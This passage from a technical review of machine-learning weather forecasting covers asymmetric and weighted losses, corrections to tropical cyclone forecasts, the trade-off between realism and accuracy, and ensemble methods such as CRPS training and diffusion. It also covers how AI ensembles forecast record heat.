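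In addition to the asymmetric loss, ExtremeCast used a diffusion model to sharpen the forecast by generating plausible fine detail. A final step made 50 noisy copies of the map and used them to widen its range of values while keeping their order. Xu and colleagues measured how well five-day forecasts identified the strongest 0.5% of winds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.43 with none of the three components, 0.52 with the loss alone, 0.58 with the other two components and 0.61 with all three. The other two components together therefore improved the score more than the loss did. The final forecast is also hard to interpret, because it is a generated sample whose range has been widened.

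Simpler asymmetric losses are easier to interpret. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) gives the two standard forms, which multiply the absolute or the squared error by one factor when the forecast is too low and another when it is too high. The table applies both to the earlier example of a river with a 6 m barrier and a 5% chance of rising from 2 m to 8 m.

| Loss | Best forecast | Chance of 8 m at which the forecast reaches the barrier |
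|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.3 m | 67% |
| Squared error, 5 times as large if too low | 3.25 m | 29% |
| Squared error, 38 times as large if too low | 6 m | 5% |
| Absolute error | 2 m | 50% |
| Absolute error, 2 times as large if too low | 2 m | 33% |
| Absolute error, 99 times as large if too low | 8 m | 1% |

With absolute error, the best forecast is a quantile, such as the 99th percentile for a factor of 99. The river has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that level, but the forecast does not give the chance of reaching the barrier. With squared error, the best forecast is an expectile, which is harder to explain to a user. The 3.25 m in the table is the average level if every outcome above the forecast counts five times.

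Quantiles work less well for a whole map. If the small storm will strike one of twenty towns, a map of 99th percentiles shows a storm in every town. Each value is correct for its own town, but the storms cannot all happen together. A model such as GraphCast would also have to use this map as the input for its next step.

*OmniCyRisk* (2026) forecasts tropical cyclone damage in each county using a squared loss that penalizes underprediction five times as heavily as overprediction. Because the damage varies by several orders of magnitude, the model predicts the logarithm of one plus the damage, which largely cancels the effect of the asymmetry. Suppose a county has a 10% chance of $1 million in damage and a 90% chance of none. The expected damage is $100,000. With damage measured in dollars, the best forecast under this loss is about $138, compared with about $3 under a symmetric one.

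Weak asymmetry can have almost no effect. Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta (2026), in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*, trained networks to estimate detailed rainfall over West Africa from coarse weather fields. They used a loss that other researchers had designed for heavy rain. For observed rainfall $y$ and a prediction $x$, it is

$$|y-x|+G(y)^2\max(0,\,y-x),$$

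where $G(y)$ is the share of rainy days at that place with less rain than $y$. The second term penalizes underestimates, more so when the rain is heavy for the location. But $G$ never exceeds 1, so an underestimate costs at most twice as much as an overestimate of the same size. The best prediction is therefore never above the 67th percentile. If a place has a 70% chance of staying dry, the best prediction is no rain, however heavy the rain might be otherwise. Sagna and colleagues found that all their single-forecast networks were too dry and lost almost all the observed variation at scales below a few hundred kilometres.

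### Weighting and oversampling rare cases

Developers can also give rare outcomes more weight, whether the forecast was too low or too high. If an outcome $Y$ has weight $w(Y)$, the forecast that minimises the weighted squared error is

$$x=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\,Y]}{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]}.$$

When squared error is weighted by outcome, the best forecast is the conditional mean under altered probabilities, in which heavily weighted outcomes are more likely than they really are. Showing the network each rare case several times has the same effect. If each flood day counts 38 times, the river's 5% chance of flooding is treated as two in three, and the best forecast rises from 2.3 m to 6 m. If warnings are issued at 6 m, the weighted forecast would catch all five floods over 100 such days and raise 95 false alarms, while the unweighted forecast would trigger no warnings. Some flood managers may prefer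 the warnings, but they need to know that the forecast uses altered probabilities.

Ning, Vetrova and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand*. They trained small networks to predict sea temperatures at 12 locations, changing only the loss. A month counted as a heatwave if its temperature was in the top 10% for that time of year. The critical success index in the table is the number of correctly forecast heatwaves divided by that number plus misses and false alarms. The figures are for forecasts one month ahead, averaged over the 12 locations.

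| Forecast | Mean squared error | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|
| Network, squared error | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Network, heatwaves weighted 1.5 times | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Network, weight grows with the size of the anomaly | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Network, same with stronger weighting | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Network, "balanced" loss that offsets the rarity of extremes | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Repeat of last month's anomaly | 0.30 | 0.39 |

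Moderate weighting improved the heatwave forecasts but reduced average accuracy. Stronger weighting made both scores worse, partly because it produced more false alarms. Two months ahead, the network trained on squared error correctly forecast no heatwaves. Training with the balanced loss raised the index from 0 to 0.20 but nearly doubled the mean squared error.

On heatwaves, none of the networks beat the simplest method, which repeats last month's departure from normal. This method does well on the index partly because a repeated series contains as many extremes as the real one. Much of the apparent benefit of weighting may therefore come from restoring variation rather than from better predicting when heatwaves will occur.

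Ning and colleagues also tried adding artificial examples of rare cases to the training data, which made the forecasts substantially worse. The procedure left gaps in the new examples that they had to fill with averages, so the result is not a fair test of oversampling in general.

Oversampling is safer when developers choose the extra cases by something the model already knows, such as location. The weight is then the same for every outcome that could follow a given input, so it cancels in the formula above and leaves the best forecast unchanged. It affects only which inputs the network learns to handle most accurately. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, with a model that adds 3 km detail to coarse weather maps. They sampled areas within 30 degrees of the equator eight times as heavily as the rest of the world. The model's extreme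 rain and wind in tropical cyclones became more realistic, without significantly worsening its results for average conditions or for storms elsewhere. It still tended to underestimate peak cyclone winds above about 40 m/s. The model generates many possible versions of each map, but the argument about weights also applies to a single forecast.

### Correcting the forecast afterwards

A correction adjusts a weather model's output without changing the model. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) corrects tropical cyclone forecasts from AIFS Single, ECMWF's deterministic AI model. Its inputs are AIFS's forecast of the storm's track and strength, the forecast winds, temperature and humidity around the storm, and estimates of the storm's recent position and strength. A set of decision-tree models and a set of small neural networks each predict the errors in AIFS's forecasts of the storm's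 maximum wind and central pressure, and a weighted average of their predictions gives the correction.

The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the system in a few hours, directed by one scientist who set the goal and checked the results. Allen and colleagues trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 70 storms from 2025, at lead times from 12 hours to seven days. They compared it with Google DeepMind's FNV3, an ensemble model built for cyclones, and with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The table gives errors in maximum wind in knots (one knot is about 0.5 m/s). A negative bias means the forecasts were too low on average.

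| Cases | Measure | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All storms | Average error | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| | Bias | −28.8 | −1.9 | −4.2 | – |
| Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Average error | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| | Bias | −35.3 | −3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Rapid intensification | Average error | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| | Bias | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

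A correction that takes little compute made a model that produced very weak storms about as accurate as the best operational forecasts. The differences in average error between AIFS-TC, FNV3 and the official forecasts are not statistically significant.

The AIFS-TC correction does more than add a constant. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, AIFS forecasts were 35 knots too low on average, but 71 knots too low when storms intensified rapidly (by at least 30 knots in a day). Adding 35 knots to every forecast would still leave those cases about 36 knots too low on average, whereas AIFS-TC leaves them 19.5 knots too low. AIFS-TC must therefore have used some information that separates storms about to strengthen from the rest.

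Part of that information is probably in the smoothed forecast. A broad, shallow dip in pressure several days ahead may come from a deep storm whose position is uncertain, and a correction can learn to associate the two. But AIFS-TC also uses the storm's initial strength, which smoothing has not affected. The AIFS grid is also too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core, so the correction compensates for more than the effects of the loss function. The results show that a forecast map with weak winds can still help predict strong ones, but they don't show how much information survives smoothing.

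The corrected wind speed is still a single central estimate. Allen and colleagues counted cases of rapid intensification twice in training, yet nearly all the remaining error in those cases comes from forecasts that were too low. Some underestimation is unavoidable because these cases were selected after the storms were known to have intensified rapidly. The official forecasts, made by people, had almost the same bias.

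### What realism costs in accuracy

Restoring damaged photographs poses the same problem as forecasting the weather. Many sharp originals could have produced the same blurred picture, and the restoration with the lowest squared error is their average, which is also blurred. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that accuracy and realism conflict under any measure of error. They measured realism by how closely the statistical distribution of restored images matches that of real ones. Once a method has the lowest possible error for its level of realism, making it more realistic increases the error.

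For squared error, they also found a limit to the cost. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, and a random draw from the true distribution of possible outcomes has exactly twice that error. The draw and the outcome have the same mean and the same variance $V$, and given the available information they are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(D-Y)^2]=V+V=2V.$$

For the river, the minimum expected squared error is 1.71, and the random draw's is 3.42. The draws are realistic in that they show 8 m on 5% of days, as the river does, but on a day when the river floods, the draw has only a 5% chance of being 8 m. This forecaster therefore misses 95% of floods, and 95% of its flood forecasts are false alarms.

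A realistic forecast can often be more accurate than a random draw. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021) showed in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* how to obtain the most accurate realistic forecast by transforming the conditional mean. The stretched mean in the earlier example is one such forecast, with a squared error of 0.40 against 0.72 for the random draw. Stretching works here because the mean varies from day to day. If the river had the same 5% chance of flooding every day, its mean would always be 2.3 m, and only a random choice could produce realistic levels.

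The adjusted spectral loss makes a similar trade-off at each scale. If the coherence $c$ stays the same, restoring the waves to full strength multiplies the minimum squared error by $2/(1+c)$. The error rises by 5% at a coherence of 0.9 and by a third at 0.5, and the increase approaches 100% as coherence falls to zero. Fine scales have the lowest coherence but hold little of the atmosphere's energy, which helps explain why Dunstan and colleagues saw only a slight rise in RMSE.

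*FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports the same trade-off between sharpness and error for single forecasts from an ensemble model. One member is much sharper than a typical deterministic AI forecast but has a larger error at long lead times, when blurring reduces error most. It still outperforms a single member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For rainfall, *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) finds that a new model can substantially reduce the trade-off between accuracy and realism. This is compatible with the theorem, because a model that has not reached the theorem's limit can still improve on both.

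A sharp forecast does not show how likely the predicted outcome is. On most days, a random draw for the dangerous river is 2 m, which is also the forecast for a river certain to stay at 2 m. A map of a full-strength hurricane reaching a port in five days could look the same whether the chance of that landfall is 90% or 10%.

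## Training models to forecast a distribution

To tell a 90% chance of landfall from a 10% chance, a forecaster needs to generate many possible weather maps and count how many show the hurricane reaching the port. Developers can produce these maps by running a deterministic model many times with small changes, by training a network with a score that evaluates whole distributions, or by training it to turn random noise into plausible weather.

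### Ensembles of deterministic forecasts

The simplest method imitates a physics-based ensemble. The developer adds small perturbations to the starting state and runs the deterministic model from each version. The perturbations cannot be too small, because AI models lack the butterfly effect and amplify tiny perturbations only slowly. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger perturbations grow at about the same rate in AI and physics-based models for several days.

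Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, built an ensemble of this kind from GraphCast as a baseline for their own model. ERA5 includes a small ensemble that shows how uncertain each starting state is, but perturbations based on it gave GraphCast's forecasts too little spread. The team therefore added smooth random patterns, about 1,200 km across, to the starting temperatures, winds and pressure patterns. The ensemble was still overconfident, meaning that the spread among its members was smaller than the error of their average. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in only 27% of comparisons, mostly at short lead times. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) still describes perturbed starting states as useful where no purpose-built ensemble model is available, or where memory or time is short.

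A lagged ensemble combines forecasts for the same moment that started at different times, so it needs no artificial perturbations. Subich and colleagues used a makeshift ensemble of this kind to test their modified loss. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compared models using lagged ensembles of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart. Some of the nine started later than the forecast they were meant to represent, so the method is better suited to comparing past forecasts than to real-time forecasting. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than Pangu-Weather on single forecasts, but the two performed almost equally well as lagged ensembles. Brenowitz and colleagues also found that training over several steps worsens the match between spread and error.

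Developers can also combine copies of a model trained from different random starting weights, which learn slightly different rules from the same data. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) describes an ensemble built from 29 copies of SFNO, a deterministic model from Nvidia, each run from several perturbed starting states. Every copy requires a full training run. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues avoid the repeated training by multiplying one trained model's weights by random factors close to 1, with a new set of factors for each ensemble member.

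Perturbing the weights of a trained network was tested on four deterministic models, with skill measured on a scale where 0 matches a forecast based on past climate and 1 is perfect. Ten days ahead, AIFS with perturbed weights scored 0.22, compared with 0.26 for AIFS ENS and 0.21 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. That is a good result for a method that needs no extra training. However, the best part of the network to perturb differed in each model, so developers would have to repeat the search for every new one.

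With any of these methods, a model trained on squared error still forecasts roughly an average. Suppose that, in the earlier river example, perturbing the starting state varies the estimated chance of a flood between 0% and 10%. The ensemble members then forecast levels between 2 m and 2.6 m, and none shows the 8 m flood, however many the developer runs.

An ensemble can nevertheless have the right total spread at a location when its members lack small-scale weather. Suppose the uncertainty in the wind at some place has a variance of 4 from broad weather patterns and 1 from small storms. An ensemble with a variance of 5 from broad patterns and none from small storms has the correct total spread, but no member contains a small storm. Adamov and colleagues found that good spread at single points can also hide too much variation at the broadest scale. In the AIFS ensemble with perturbed weights,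 the spread at individual grid points was only about 10% too large at ten days, but the members' averages over the whole map varied 2.5 times as much as their errors justified, because each set of altered weights shifted the entire map up or down.

### The continuous ranked probability score

To get members that each resemble real weather, developers can train the network on a score for a whole set of forecasts. The most common choice is the CRPS. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, the score is

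$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\right)^2dz.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y\le z]$ is 1 if the outcome was at or below $z$ and 0 if it was higher. At every level $z$, the score therefore takes a squared error between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome. If the true probability is $G(z)$, the same algebra as for the conditional mean gives an expected squared error of

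$$(F(z)-G(z))^2+G(z)(1-G(z)),$$

which is lowest when $F(z)=G(z)$. The best forecast under the CRPS is thus the true probability at every level, which makes it a proper scoring rule. The CRPS still rewards a conditional mean, but the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, and the probabilities at all levels together describe the whole distribution.

For an ensemble, an equivalent form is easier to use:

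$$\text{CRPS}=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error. Without that term, every member would score best at the median, and the whole ensemble would collapse onto one value.

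Suppose the wind at a town will be either 10 or 30 m/s, with equal probability. The table shows the CRPS of three large ensembles. Each ensemble's score is the same whichever wind occurs.

| Members (m/s) | Average distance from outcome | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half at 10, half at 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Half at 0, half at 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

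Moving the members from 20 m/s to the two possible winds does not change their average distance from the outcome, so the second term halves the score. Moving them further apart adds 10 to the first term but only 5 to the second, so the score gets worse again. The CRPS therefore rewards the right amount of spread, but the reward is much weaker when one of the outcomes is rare.

### Correcting for small training ensembles

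Running many members at every training step would take too much memory and time, so developers often use as few as two. With so few members, the usual estimate of the CRPS is noticeably biased. It averages the distances over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, which always adds a distance of zero. This understates the spread by half with two members and by one sixteenth with 16. Training on this estimate rewards spread too little, so the model's members end up too close together.

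The fair CRPS corrects this by averaging only over pairs of different members. For $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ it is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

With two members, the score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. The two members are independent draws from the same distribution, so they often fall on the same side of the outcome. When they do, a wider distribution generally gives a worse score, so the network can't get a perfect score by placing its members very far apart.

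*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a remaining flaw in the fair CRPS. If one of two ensemble members matches the outcome exactly, the loss is zero however far off the other member is, so training does not correct that member. Exact matches become more likely when developers train with coarsely rounded numbers to save computing time. The paper therefore uses an "almost fair" CRPS, made of 95% fair CRPS and 5% of the ordinary estimate. With one exact match, the loss is then 1.25% of the other member's error. If that member's temperature forecast is 10 degrees off, the loss is only 0.125, but that is enough to push the forecast toward the outcome.

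*FourCastNet 3*, which describes an ensemble model from Nvidia, reports that the fair CRPS occasionally made early training unstable. Training began with the ordinary estimate and 16 members, which keeps the bias small, then switched to the fair version with two members and later four.

### How random noise enters the network

A network always produces the same output from the same input, so an ensemble model needs a source of randomness. Lang and colleagues add it through layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers inside a network to a common average and spread, then multiplies them by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. In AIFS-CRPS, the factor and offset also depend on random numbers. Each ensemble member gets new random numbers at each of the model's 40,320 internal grid points for every six-hour step.

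During training, the members start from the same ERA5 state and differ only in this noise. If the noise had no effect on the network's output, the members would be identical and the score would include no reward for spread. If the effect were too large, the members would be too far from the outcome. The network therefore learns how much the forecast should vary in different situations.

AIFS-CRPS has largely the same architecture as an earlier deterministic AIFS trained on squared error, so comparing the two gives fairly good evidence about the effect of the training objective. The deterministic model lost more and more fine detail over ten days, whereas individual members of AIFS-CRPS kept a realistic amount. Early versions of AIFS-CRPS had too much fine detail, because small-scale noise built up from step to step and made smooth pressure patterns look wiggly. The developers reduced the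 noise by adding each predicted change to a coarsened copy of the previous state, so that old errors in the fine detail could not carry over.

Google DeepMind's FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, uses far less noise. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) give each member 32 random numbers per six-hour step. The same numbers adjust the layer normalisation throughout the network, at every location on the globe. They also trained four separate networks to represent uncertainty about the model itself, and each supplies 14 of the 56 members. U-Cast gets much of its randomness by switching off randomly chosen parts of its network, as *Beyond the record* describes.

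### Realistic maps from separate scores

FGN's loss scores each variable at each location separately, then averages the results. Such a loss can give scrambled maps the same score as realistic ones. *FourCastNet 3* illustrates this with a thought experiment that shuffles the members of a perfect ensemble separately at every location. Each location keeps the same set of values, so the average CRPS doesn't change, but each map becomes a patchwork of unrelated weather.

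Nvidia's developers dealt with this by adding a second term to the loss of FourCastNet 3. To compute it, they express each map as a sum of waves of different sizes and calculate the CRPS for each wave's coefficient. This term penalises scrambled maps, which vary far too much from one grid point to the next. They also feed the network spatially structured noise, made up of eight random maps with patterns ranging from broad to fine.

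FGN has no such term, yet its maps are coherent. Alet and colleagues suspect this is because its randomness is so limited. One forecast step has 87 million output values, but for a given starting state they can vary in only 32 independent ways. Imagine two neighbouring towns whose forecasts depend on a single shared random number. To score well at either town, the network has to use that number to vary the weather there between calm and stormy. It could make one town stormy exactly when the other is calm, and the loss would be just as low. But the network applies the same learned weights at both towns, so the easiest solution is for the number to have a similar effect on both.

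Alet and colleagues present this as speculation, and a network of this kind is not guaranteed to produce coherent maps. They ruled out some other explanations. A smaller version of FGN, with one network instead of four and no multi-step training, still outperformed GenCast on nearly every measure. The full version was also 8.7% better than GenCast on averages over areas of various sizes, which depend on how values at neighbouring places vary together. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* adds that FGN's tropical cyclones have a realistic relationship between wind and pressure, although the loss scores the two separately.

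AIFS-CRPS also keeps realistic detail, even though it uses separate noise at each internal grid point, so FGN's small number of random inputs is probably not the whole explanation. Both networks pass information between neighbouring places, which may be enough to keep the forecasts for those places consistent with each other. FGN may even have slightly too few random inputs. Some of its humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suggest that a few more inputs might remove it.

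### Generating weather from noise

GenCast, an earlier ensemble model from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of model behind many AI image generators. In training, the developers take a real 12-hour change in the weather from ERA5 and add random noise of varying strength. The network receives the noisy change and the two preceding weather states, and estimates the original change. Its loss is a weighted squared error, so the network learns a conditional mean, which here is the average of all the real changes that could have produced the noisy one.

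To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean map, and the program moves the noisy map partway towards that estimate. It then repeats this with the slightly cleaner map. GenCast works through 20 noise levels, using the network 39 times, to produce one 12-hour step. The result becomes an input for the next step.

The river with a 5% chance of reaching 8 m shows how a series of averages can end in a sharp outcome. In the table, an ideal network estimates the river's level from a noisy value in two forecasts, one starting from a typical random value and the other from an unusually high one. The table gives the noise remaining at each stage as a standard deviation.

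| Noise | Typical start: noisy value | Network's estimate | High start: noisy value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.3 m | 2.3 m | 42.4 m | 2.5 m |
| 3 m | 2.2 m | 2.0 m | 9.4 m | 5.0 m |
| 1 m | 2.1 m | 2.0 m | 8.1 m | 8.0 m |

When the noise is strong, the noisy value contains almost no information about the river, and both estimates are close to the conditional mean of 2.3 m. As the noise decreases, the estimates depend more on the partly cleaned value, until one settles at 2 m and the other at 8 m. With an ideal network and small enough steps, the highest 5% of starting values lead to 8 m and the rest to 2 m. Repeated forecasts therefore show floods at the correct rate of 5%, even though every estimate along the way minimizes expected squared error.

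A deterministic model in effect reports only the first row, 2.3 m. This forecast leaves out the flood because the model's developers use a single conditional mean as the final forecast, not because of squared error itself.

As expected, Price and colleagues found that individual GenCast forecasts had nearly as much fine detail as ERA5, even 15 days ahead, but the average of 50 of them was blurry and resembled GraphCast's forecast. GenCast's wind speeds also had almost no bias, because each individual forecast has a definite wind direction.

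Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, and *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) explains how it works for weather. In the simplest form, the developer mixes a random noise map with a real weather map in some proportion and trains the network, again with a squared-error loss, to predict the direction from the noise to the real map. To generate a forecast, the program starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

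ArchesWeatherGen makes a forecast with a deterministic model trained on squared error, then uses a flow-matching network to generate possible differences between that forecast and the actual weather. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), this trains faster than generating the complete weather state. The deterministic model's estimate of the conditional mean is useful here because the flow-matching network adds back the variation that averaging removed.

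### What an ensemble of 50 can miss

Even a perfect ensemble model gives only a sample of what could happen. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, the chance that none of 50 shows an event with a probability of 1% is

$$0.99^{50}\approx0.605.$$

Exactly one member shows the event in about 31% of forecasts, and two or more do in the remaining 9%. A forecaster who counts members therefore estimates the probability at 0% most of the time and at 2% or more otherwise, but never at the correct 1%. These errors average out over many forecasts, but someone deciding whether to evacuate must rely on a single forecast.

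| Probability of the event | Chance that all 50 members miss it | Members needed for a 95% chance that at least one shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

If an event appears in none of the 50 ensemble members, that is weak evidence that it won't happen. An event with a probability of nearly 6% would be missing from one such ensemble in twenty.

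Estimating a small probability takes more members than detecting it. With 7,424 members, about 74 would show a 1% event, and the estimated probability would usually lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, 2024) describes an ensemble of this size, produced from the 29 SFNO copies for every day of summer 2023. The ensemble included values four standard deviations from its average, and the actual weather fell outside its range less often than with a smaller ensemble.

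Adding members to an ensemble does not correct a wrong distribution. If an event's true probability is 1% but the model's members show it in 0.2% of cases, a larger ensemble only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.2%.

### Training costs, running costs and use in 2026

The table compares the computing needed by four ensemble models with a quarter-degree grid. Each training figure is the number of chips multiplied by the training time, as reported by Lang and colleagues, Alet and colleagues, Price and colleagues, and *FourCastNet 3*. A chip-day is one processor running for one day. The models used different chips, so only large differences are meaningful.

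| Model | Training (chip-days) | Network runs for one 15-day member | Time for one member on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | about 900 | 60 | 4 minutes |
| FourCastNet 3 | about 3,700 | 60 | 1 minute |
| FGN (four networks) | about 1,960 | 60 | just under 1 minute |
| GenCast | about 160 | 1,170 | 8 minutes |

GenCast takes by far the least compute to train and the most to run. Its network is small, and the developers trained it only on single steps. CRPS training has to run at least two members for every case, and all three models trained that way were also trained to forecast several steps ahead, which takes more compute. Once trained, these models run their network only once per step, while GenCast runs its network 39 times.

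How long FGN would take to make up for its extra 1,800 chip-days of training depends on the size of the ensemble. A centre that runs 50 members four times a day would save roughly 350 chip-days a year by using FGN instead of GenCast, so it would take about five years. With 1,000 members, it would take about three months. This comparison leaves out accuracy. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time that Alet and colleagues tested.

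All four need little computation compared with physics-based forecasting. *FourCastNet 3* reports that one IFS forecast takes about an hour on 96 processors, though IFS uses a much finer grid. Researchers are also trying to make diffusion faster. *Tyche* (2026) identifies repeated noise removal as GenCast's main use of computation and lists newer models, such as Swift, that generate a forecast step with a single run of the network.

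Smaller models need much less computing. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) reports that a climate version of ArchesWeatherGen's flow-matching network trained in a day and a half on four chips. Each copy of the deterministic model it builds on took the same time to train. Generating extra ensemble members requires only new noise, not more training.

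Some of these methods are already in daily use. ECMWF's AIFS ENS is based on AIFS-CRPS. Google produces operational forecasts with FGN and with a version of GenCast fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. Nvidia trained the published version of FourCastNet 3 only on ERA5, so a weather centre might need to fine-tune it before using it operationally.

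## How well probabilistic models forecast extremes

A model trained to forecast a distribution should show rare events in about the right share of its ensemble members. Three studies from October 2026 tested whether AI ensembles do this for record heat, records of several kinds, and tropical cyclones. The AI ensembles mostly did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, but the leading ones still underestimated tropical cyclones' peak winds.

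### Record heat in 2022

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares FGN and GenCast with IFS-ENS on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses. The researchers checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0 and defined records as Zhang and colleagues did, but separately for each hour of the day.

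Many weather centres correct raw ensemble output before using it, so the study also includes a corrected version of IFS-ENS. The correction replaces the ensemble members at each grid point with a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on those of the members. The researchers fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

The table includes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if it did not). The last column compares the sum of the forecast probabilities with the number of records that occurred. The first column covers all lead times, and the other two cover forecasts made three days ahead.

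| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score over IFS-ENS | Records forecast per 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 39–45% | – | 68 |
| IFS-ENS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 139 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | about 105 |
| FGN | 9–17% | 24% | 103 |

(The study gives the inverse of the last column, the ratio of observed to forecast records, which is 1.48 for IFS-ENS, 0.72 for its corrected version and 0.97 for FGN.)

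For about two in five records, all 50 IFS-ENS members forecast temperatures below the observed one. In London on 19 July 2022, every member was too cool both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while GenCast gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The AI models were not always closer to the observed temperature. In Brussels that day, their early forecasts were too hot, and later ones corrected the error.

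The corrected IFS-ENS missed as few records as FGN, but partly because it forecast too many. A count of missed records includes only cases where a record occurred, so it has the weakness of outcome selection described earlier. The Brier score includes all cases, and by that measure the correction closed only a little over half of the gap between IFS-ENS and FGN.

IFS-ENS was a fairly weak baseline for surface temperature. At short lead times, the spread of its members was only 65–70% of the error of their average, and observed temperatures were above every member's forecast far more often than below every member's forecast. ECMWF has since given the ensemble a finer grid. The AI models' Brier score advantage also shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

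### Tail calibration

A model can forecast the correct total number of records only because its errors cancel out, and the total does not measure how far temperatures rise beyond the old record. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proposed a fuller check called tail calibration, which requires values beyond a high threshold to be both as frequent and as severe as forecast.

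To check severity, take the part of each forecast distribution that lies beyond the threshold and look only at cases where the outcome was beyond it too. Half of those outcomes should be above the median of that part, a tenth above its 90th percentile, and so on. If $F(t)$ is the forecast probability of staying at or below the threshold $t$, and $F_t$ is the forecast distribution of values beyond it, the two conditions are

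$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(F_t(Y)\le u \mid Y>t\big)=u \ \text{ for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Allen, Koh and colleagues state them in the limit as the threshold $t$ approaches the highest possible outcome, but in practice researchers check them at fixed high thresholds.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Allen, Koh and colleagues describe a forecaster whose distributions are right on average but unrelated to the situation on the day. Extremes occur as often as this forecaster predicts, but the forecasts usually understate how far they exceed the threshold. A forecast can also meet both conditions and still be of little use. A forecaster who gave the river in the earlier example a 5% chance of flooding every day, whatever the weather, would be perfectly calibrated if it flooded on 5% of days.

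FGN and GenCast came close to meeting both conditions for heat in 2022, even for record heat. The share of outcomes below any given level of the forecast tail was within two percentage points of what it should have been. This result matters for FGN because it was trained on the CRPS, which some researchers had suspected favours overconfident forecasts.

The result depends on which dataset of past weather the forecasts are checked against. HRES-fc0 contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Checking the same forecasts against ERA5 removed the AI models' clear advantage. IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, when it was night over most land, but the AI models had the better score twelve hours later, in daytime. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat IFS-ENS when checked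 against ERA5 but did worst of all the models when checked against HRES-fc0.

Weather stations offer a more neutral test, because neither AI model was trained directly on their data. Against 5,778 stations, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS at three days and 19% better at three and a half. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS. This is probably partly because a forecast for a grid cell some 28 km across cannot capture the peaks at a single thermometer. People who need a forecast for one town would have to correct the AI output as well.

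### Far beyond the old record

Most new records beat the old ones by a small margin. *Beyond the record* examines heat, cold and wind records broken by larger margins over land in 2022, using four AI ensembles: FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The researchers measured each margin in units of the local variation in yearly extremes. If the hottest July temperature in one place typically varies by 2 °C from year to year, a margin of two units means 4 °C above the July record.

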